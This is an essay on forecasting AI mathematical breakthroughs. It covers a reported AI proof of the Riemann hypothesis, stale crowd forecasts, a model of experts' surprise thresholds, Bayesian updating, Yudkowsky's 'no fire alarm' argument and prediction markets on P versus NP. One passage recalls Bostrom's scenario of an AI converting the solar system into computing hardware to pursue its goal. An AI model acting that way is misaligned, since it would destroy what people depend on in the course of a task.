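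Predictions that look strikingly accurate are just as unreliable when someone picks them out afterwards. On 20 July 2026, a social media user called Myk described the Riemann hypothesis being proved on 21 November, the day the Lean community certified the proof. The same post also described the proof fitting in a tweet and Gödel's theorem falling in February 2027. If 365 people each named a random day in the coming year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them named the right day. In March 2025, Litt joked about a person who thinks AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but Apple won't deliver a Siri based on a language model until 2027. At the time, Litt was betting against AI proving the hypothesis in 2026.

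The bet with Schwartz is better evidence than either, because both men committed money to a stated deadline. But the even odds suggest only that Schwartz put the chance above 50% and Litt below it. Zvi points out that Litt could easily have hedged at those odds. For instance, if a market had sold a contract for $10 that paid $200 on a proof by the end of 2026, Litt could have bought one and been nearly certain of a profit. As Zvi describes it, the bet also didn't require the proof to come from an AI, so a complete proof by Masullo would have won it for Schwartz.

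Litt's larger bet, with Besiroglu, remains open. He told Epoch AI that 25% now felt slightly low, and in a February 2026 essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he wrote that he expected to lose. The terms require AI to produce such papers regularly, so one spectacular counterexample wouldn't settle the bet, although Litt said that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably do that already.

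### Stale entries in a crowd's median

Many people enter a forecast on Metaculus once and never return. Suppose eleven people chose 2060 two years ago and forgot about the question, while the other ten forecasters have just changed their answers to 2028. The unweighted median is still 2060. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but can't remove it on a question with few active users.

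Zvi thinks this happened with the Riemann hypothesis, and that people who were paying attention would have predicted a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The median forecast moved from 2059 to 2035 within a year, as one would expect if forecasters were catching up at different speeds with evidence that had been public for months.

The median forecast for the strict question about an independent AI moved only slightly later, although an AI had settled the unit distance conjecture between the two surveys. It was June 2035 when measured in November 2025, and December 2035 when measured in June 2026. With only 17 forecasters left in June, one or two people joining or leaving could cause a shift of that size. The spread of their answers is more informative and shows a great deal of disagreement, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030 and a 7.3% chance of one after 2070.

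Prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds, according to Understanding AI, so stale entries can't be the whole explanation. Traders lose money if they leave outdated prices in place, and they can react within days, as they did on P versus NP after the proof. People who were following events closely also failed to foresee it.

### A question about a linking conjecture

None of these forecasts is about the milestone. Metaculus lists three similar questions beside isinlor's, all about when somebody will solve a problem. Someone may have posed a question elsewhere about AI conjectures, but it would need unusually careful terms to be useful.

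Litt's interview offers a start. Among the signs of real research ability that he would look for, he included an interesting new definition, and the discovery of a new phenomenon "even just conjecturally". He also suggested judging a new idea by waiting five years and counting the results that people had proved with it. That is a good test of importance but a slow one, so a workable question might combine a panel's vote with a shorter wait. Its terms could be:

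1. By 31 December 2029, an AI system writes down a precise mathematical statement that relates objects from two fields.
2. The developer deposits the full record of the work with an outside archive. In that record, the relation first appears in the system's output, and no person had suggested comparing those objects.
3. A specialist from each field searches the literature and finds neither the relation nor published results from which it follows directly.
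4. The statement holds in at least 100 varied cases that the system had not used to find it, or somebody proves an important special case. Nobody disproves it within a year.
5. Five mathematicians with no ties to the developer vote by the end of 2031. At least four must agree that specialists had not expected the relation and would want to know whether it is true.
6. A proof, a journal publication or a prize is not required, and a disproof after the vote doesn't change the answer.

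Conway and Norton's moonshine conjecture of 1979 would probably have passed if a machine had made it. McKay's original remark would not have, because it was an observation about two numbers, not yet a precise statement. The knot conjecture would fail because people wrote it, and the gluon formula would fail because it stays within one field.

Taniyama's conjecture would have been excluded if the fifth term replaced the vote with a mechanical rule requiring the objects to belong to different areas of the Mathematics Subject Classification, the scheme that journals use to sort papers. That scheme puts both modular forms and elliptic curves over the fractions under number theory. A panel voting after two years might also have turned the conjecture down, because Taniyama suggested it in 1955 and it became widely known only in the 1960s.

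The second term is the hardest to enforce, because an archive can show what people told the system during the work but not what the system had learned in training. If a mathematician's unpublished suggestion had reached the training data, as the Copenhagen group's research may have reached Claude, the specialists searching the literature wouldn't find it either.

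## How a surprise threshold changes a timeline estimate

Two mathematicians can agree on what AI can do today and how fast it is improving, yet give very different dates for a breakthrough because one is harder to impress. An expert's *surprise threshold* is the least impressive result that would make them revise their view of AI. The expert may be forecasting when AI will reach that threshold, as Fridman asked Tao to do in 2025, or may already have a forecast and be waiting for such a result before changing it.

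### The threshold as the event

Suppose a single number measures AI's mathematical ability and grows by r points a year. If the threshold lies d points above the present level, AI reaches it after

T = d / r

years. With d = 30 and r = 15, that is two years. (The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a scale for measuring how impressive a result is.)

But experts get used to what AI can do. If familiarity raises the threshold by b points a year, AI gains on it by only r − b points a year, so

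T = d / (r − b)

With b = 10, the two years become six, and with b = 14 they become thirty. If b is 15 or more, AI never reaches the threshold, even though it improves as fast as before.

A moving threshold also magnifies disagreements. Suppose one expert thinks r is 12 and another thinks it is 18. With a fixed threshold they expect the event in 2.5 and 1.7 years, a gap of ten months. If both also have b = 10, they expect it in 15 years and 3.75 years.

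The threshold in Fridman's question can move, because Tao would judge the news by what he was used to by then. The threshold for "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis" is fixed, so b is zero. Tao's answer falls somewhere in between, because it names an event, but mathematicians may expect more of a "meaningful" conjecture once machines produce good ones every week.

### Whether thresholds really move

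In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt describes how a threshold can move. He thinks looking at the finished proof is often the best way to judge how hard a problem was. He considers this a little dangerous with AI, because once a model finds a proof, people decide that the problem can't have been very hard.

The experts who marked down AI's mathematical results in late 2025 had good reasons. On 30 November, Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had taken about six hours to solve Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, was impressed but pointed out that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out an assumption in two of the three papers that discuss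 the problem, and that without it the problem follows from a known result. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had only found overlooked solutions on the internet.

These criticisms would apply equally to a person's solution, so they show that the results were less impressive than they had seemed, and b can stay at zero. A threshold moves only if people would have admired the same work before they got used to AI, or would still admire it from a person. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University applied the second test to one of OpenAI's October proofs when he said that a person who had done it would get "an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*). Asking whether people would admire each new result if a person had produced it is a simple way to keep a threshold fixed.

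There is some evidence that thresholds do move. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people had proposed as signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has since achieved them, and most people didn't conclude that AGI was imminent. But the people who dismissed a sign may not have been the ones who proposed it, so the list doesn't show how far any one expert's threshold moved. Forshaw quotes a newspaper that wrote, after the Riemann proof, that producing proofs "was never the whole job" and that understanding them matters more. Many mathematicians had said the same for decades, so for them this was not a new standard.

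Surprise at AI results does not always wear off soon. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis a "colossal shock", and the full proof six weeks later "several orders of magnitude more shocking". The second result was also much harder, so his threshold for surprise may have risen in between, but AI's results improved faster.

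### The threshold as a reason to change one's mind

The second use concerns an expert who expects slow progress and plans to reconsider if AI does something striking. Probability theory limits how such a person can behave. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "progress will be fast", and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H after observing E. A coherent forecaster's current belief is therefore the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. They can expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction. If they could, they should already have moved that way.

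Suppose an expert gives fast progress a probability of 30%. They think a striking result has a 40% chance of arriving within the year if progress is fast, and a 2% chance if it is slow. The overall chance of the result is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.134

The fast case contributes 0.12 of the 0.134 probability of the result, so the result would raise the expert's belief in fast progress to 0.12/0.134, or about 90%. Without the result, the belief should fall to 0.18/0.866, or about 21%. The weighted average is 0.134 × 90% + 0.866 × 21%, which is the original 30%.

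To turn these beliefs into dates, suppose a later milestone will arrive in 3 years if progress is fast and in 20 if it is slow.

| | Chance | Belief in fast progress | Average time to the milestone | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 30% | 14.9 years | 20 years |
| Striking result | 13.4% | 90% | 4.8 years | 3 years |
| No such result | 86.6% | 21% | 16.5 years | 20 years |

All times count from today. The average follows the rule because the small chance of a large drop balances the large chance of a small rise. The median doesn't follow it, because it stays at 20 years until the belief in fast progress passes 50%, then falls straight to 3. Someone who reports only a median can therefore look stubborn for years and then seem to panic, although their beliefs were coherent throughout.

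An expert who stays at 30% every year without a striking result, but jumps to 90% when one arrives, is updating incoherently. On average, that expert would expect to be at 38% in a year's time, and so should not be at 30% now. A year without a striking result should lower the estimate. If the yearly chances stayed the same, three such years would take it from 30% to about 9%.

A higher threshold makes a surprising result more convincing but less useful as a signal. Suppose the expert waits for a result that has a 5% chance of happening within the year if progress is fast and a 0.1% chance if it is slow. If it happens, the expert's belief that progress is fast rises to 96%. But even if progress is fast, the expert will probably see no such result that year, and its absence lowers the belief only to 29%. Someone who ignores lesser evidence while waiting for this result will learn very little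 for a long time.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to wait for a decisive sign of AGI, because none will come. He argued this in an essay that his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter*, shortly before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero.

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while watching the others, who were doing the same.

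A fire alarm gets these people out of the building, though Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. The alarm creates common knowledge, so that everyone hears it, knows that the others hear it, and can leave without looking foolish. He argues that there will be signs that AGI is coming but no equivalent of a fire alarm, and that people will be able to dispute every sign until an AGI is running.

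Part of Yudkowsky's case is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky adds that the people who know most determine when a breakthrough happens, so the difficulties an average researcher sees are poor evidence about the date.

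These examples are selective, and Simon and Newell's forecast of a theorem-proving computer erred in the opposite direction. But Yudkowsky claims that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as it does two years before, not that "fifty years" is always wrong.

The first impressive feats a machine achieves will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly they learned that a computer could play chess well without general methods. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was different because its techniques were more general, but he conceded that anyone could argue Go had just turned out to be easy. By this reasoning, people can be right to lower their opinion of a feat after a machine achieves it, but they are wrong to do so every time, regardless of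 how general the machine is.

#### The least impressive feat

At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, they tentatively gave two answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%. Within months a new method had raised it to about 70%, which narrowed the gap but had not proved the forecast wrong by the time he wrote.

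In the simple model above, an ordinary forecasting question fixes d and asks for T. Yudkowsky's question fixes T at two years and asks for d. An expert whose best guess for r is 15, but who can't rule out 25, has to name something more than 50 points away, rather than the 30 suggested by the best guess alone. The expert therefore has to think about how fast progress might be, which giving a single distant date doesn't require. Yudkowsky argues that anyone with a detailed model of the next ten years should have had answers ready.

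A mathematical example comes from late 2024. In *Punctuated equilibria*, noeticengines quotes Tao's view that FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, would resist AI for "several years at least". About two months later, OpenAI's model o3 solved 25.2% of them, up from a previous best of 2%. Tao may have had the harder problems in mind, but this was the kind of specific forecast that Yudkowsky had asked the panel for, and it soon looked doubtful.

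Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, took the opposite view and proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni* argues that canaries help only if enough time passes between their collapse and AGI. If a canary is 30 points away, AGI is 45 points away and r is 15, the canary gives one year's warning, which isn't much use to someone who needs five years to prepare. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, and another added that the researchers should also say how much warning it would give.

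### One question, two dates

Yudkowsky's best evidence that experts had not thought hard about their dates is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented work at two large machine-learning conferences in 2015. Some estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this an even chance within 121 years. A random subset instead estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 44 years.

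The estimated date when machines could do every occupation was 77 years later than the date when they could do every task. It should have been no later, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

Yudkowsky argues that the respondents had no real estimate and gave the answer that seemed socially acceptable. Readers of his essay offered a less damning explanation, that each answer encouraged respondents to make the next one later. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for four particular jobs, then for an occupation they expected to be automated especially late, and only then for all occupations. Even so, a date that moves by 77 years because of the preceding questions can't rest on a firm estimate.

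The order of questions could also change estimates of when AI will make a surprising discovery. Suppose an interviewer asks a mathematician when AI will prove an ordinary lemma, then a good theorem, then a famous one, and finally when it will propose a linking conjecture. The mathematician will probably give a later date for the conjecture than if that were the only question, even if their threshold for surprise stays the same.

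### Advice to react in advance

On 22 December 2024, after o3's results startled many people, Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that unless everyone died first, they would predictably get that news one day, so they could feel that way now "instead of acting surprised LATER". He said he had his own reactions to such news in 1996, 2001, 2003 and 2015, as he came to expect different parts of it. Zvi quotes the post alongside the news of the actual proof.

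The advice follows from the rule about expected beliefs if someone is certain that the event will happen. News of a proof then gives them no new evidence about whether AI can prove the hypothesis. But a proof in 2026 would suggest much faster progress than one in 2050, and they can't sensibly make that update before they know the date.

Four days after Yudkowsky's post, Zvi amended it in *AI 96 o3 but not yet for thee*. He told readers to feel the shock now, undo a little of it every day that the estimated date moves later, and keep some for the day the news arrives. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had described the same pattern with a 20-sided die. If you roll until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 rolls. After each failure you should still expect to need 20 more, so the estimated finish moves one roll later. When a 1 comes up, you have needed only one more roll instead of the expected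 20. You can predict this final jump, but you can't use it to improve the estimate.

Zvi also noted that one can coherently expect to be surprised if big surprises arrive at random, at an unknown rate, and vary enormously in size. A forecaster can then be fairly sure that something startling will happen next year and still be startled by it, because they don't know what it will be. Beforehand, they can adjust their estimate of how often such things happen.

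### How people reacted to the Riemann proof

When the news came, Zvi reported only a small shift in his views. The timing had surprised him, but earlier results in mathematics had already mostly changed his mind. The worked case shows why two sensible people could react so differently. The striking result was 20 times as likely if progress was fast, and it raised an expert's probability of fast progress from 30% to 90%. For someone already at 90% because of the earlier results of 2026, a second result with the same ratio would add only about nine points. The true gain would be smaller, because results from closely related models aren't independent evidence.

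Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a canary for dangerously advanced AI. He compared an AI proof of it to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons grade, but the process that made it might be able to enrich it further. Before such a proof, he said, one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI was solving just happened to be easy for it.

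Naming a problem in advance answers that worry, because nobody chose it after seeing what AI had solved. But people may still have misjudged what the problem required, as they did with chess, which they had also named in advance. It is also unclear how widely people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. Understanding AI traces some of the hypothesis's symbolic importance to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI that has to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. In that story, proving the hypothesis is the AI's goal, not a sign that such an AI is near.

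Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took the proof to mean that superintelligence is imminent, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. He added that many physicists would call the atomic bomb simple homework by comparison. Dave Kasten, whom Zvi quotes, called the proof an archetypal example of what one would expect to see in a takeoff, a period of runaway progress in AI. He may be right, but the size of the update also depends on how likely such a proof would be without a takeoff. If the striking result in the worked case had a 20% chance even with slow progress, it would raise the belief in fast progress from 30% to only 46%.

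#### Success in fields with a checker

The main objection to all these readings is that the proof may be weak evidence of what AI can do outside mathematics and programming. Understanding AI describes a possible world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Part of the reason is that software can check proofs. As Hindustan Times explains, a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only those that pass Lean's check survive. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, 5,000 independent attempts would contain at least one correct proof 99% of the time, and Lean would identify it. The same success rate would be useless for planning a wedding, because nobody could test 5,000 weddings. Andrew Blumberg was unsurprised by the Jacobian counterexample for a similar reason.

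The worked case can account for the objection if we split fast progress in two. We can assign 15% to fast progress everywhere, 15% to fast progress only in fields with a reliable checker, and 70% to slow progress. If the striking result is equally likely in both fast cases, it raises each of them to 45%. The expert should now expect much more from AI in mathematics, but the result doesn't show which fast case is true, so forecasts for fields without a reliable checker should move less. Tao's milestone has more in common with those fields than it seems to, because Lean can't check whether a conjecture is important.

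Yudkowsky answers that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, fast progress might not stay limited to checkable fields for long. Understanding AI also says that proving the hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that goes into better models, but that nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

Yudkowsky predicted these disagreements in 2017, but they only weakly support his essay because almost any sign would leave somebody unconvinced. A canary doesn't count as a fire alarm in his sense because people don't agree on what it means.

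### The market on P versus NP

P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can efficiently solve every puzzle whose answers are easy to check, such as a very large Sudoku. *AI, kvantové počítače a budúcnosť krypta* (Forgacs, 2026) cites a 2019 poll in which 88% of respondents, and 99% of the experts among them, thought the answer was no. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the date of a proof would surprise people more than the answer.

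Within about a week in November, real-money prediction markets raised the chance that somebody would resolve the question before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi called this an overreaction. He thought 5% had been too low but had no strong opinion on the new figure. He also thought the markets' 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days was too high, and their odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

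The worked case helps show how large the jump was. Suppose that somebody can resolve P versus NP before 2028 only if progress is fast, and that the Riemann proof matters only as evidence of fast progress. The expert who started at 30% becomes three times as confident in fast progress, so a 5% chance of an answer rises to 15%. For that chance to rise tenfold, traders would have to have put fast progress at 10% or less beforehand and been practically certain of it afterwards.

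The Riemann proof wasn't the only news, however. Forgacs gives 24 November as the date of a claim that Claude had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. People had not yet verified the claim. Zvi's 37 days date the price to about the same time. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports that OpenAI separately announced a proof of the same statement, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now thought for the first time that an answer to P versus NP might be near. As recently as June, Lance Fortnow, another specialist, had written that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Some of the rise may therefore have been a reasonable response to more direct evidence.

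The prices are also inconsistent with a constant daily chance of an answer. At a constant rate, a 50% chance before 2028 would imply about 6% in the first 37 days, well below the market's 16%, while 16% in 37 days would imply about 85% by the end of 2027. Traders may have suspected that somebody already had a proof, which would justify a high price for the first few weeks, or they may just have been excited.

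The problem was still unsolved on 27 November, according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026). If the year ends without a verified answer, a trader who believed both the 16% and the 50% should lower the 50% to about 40%.
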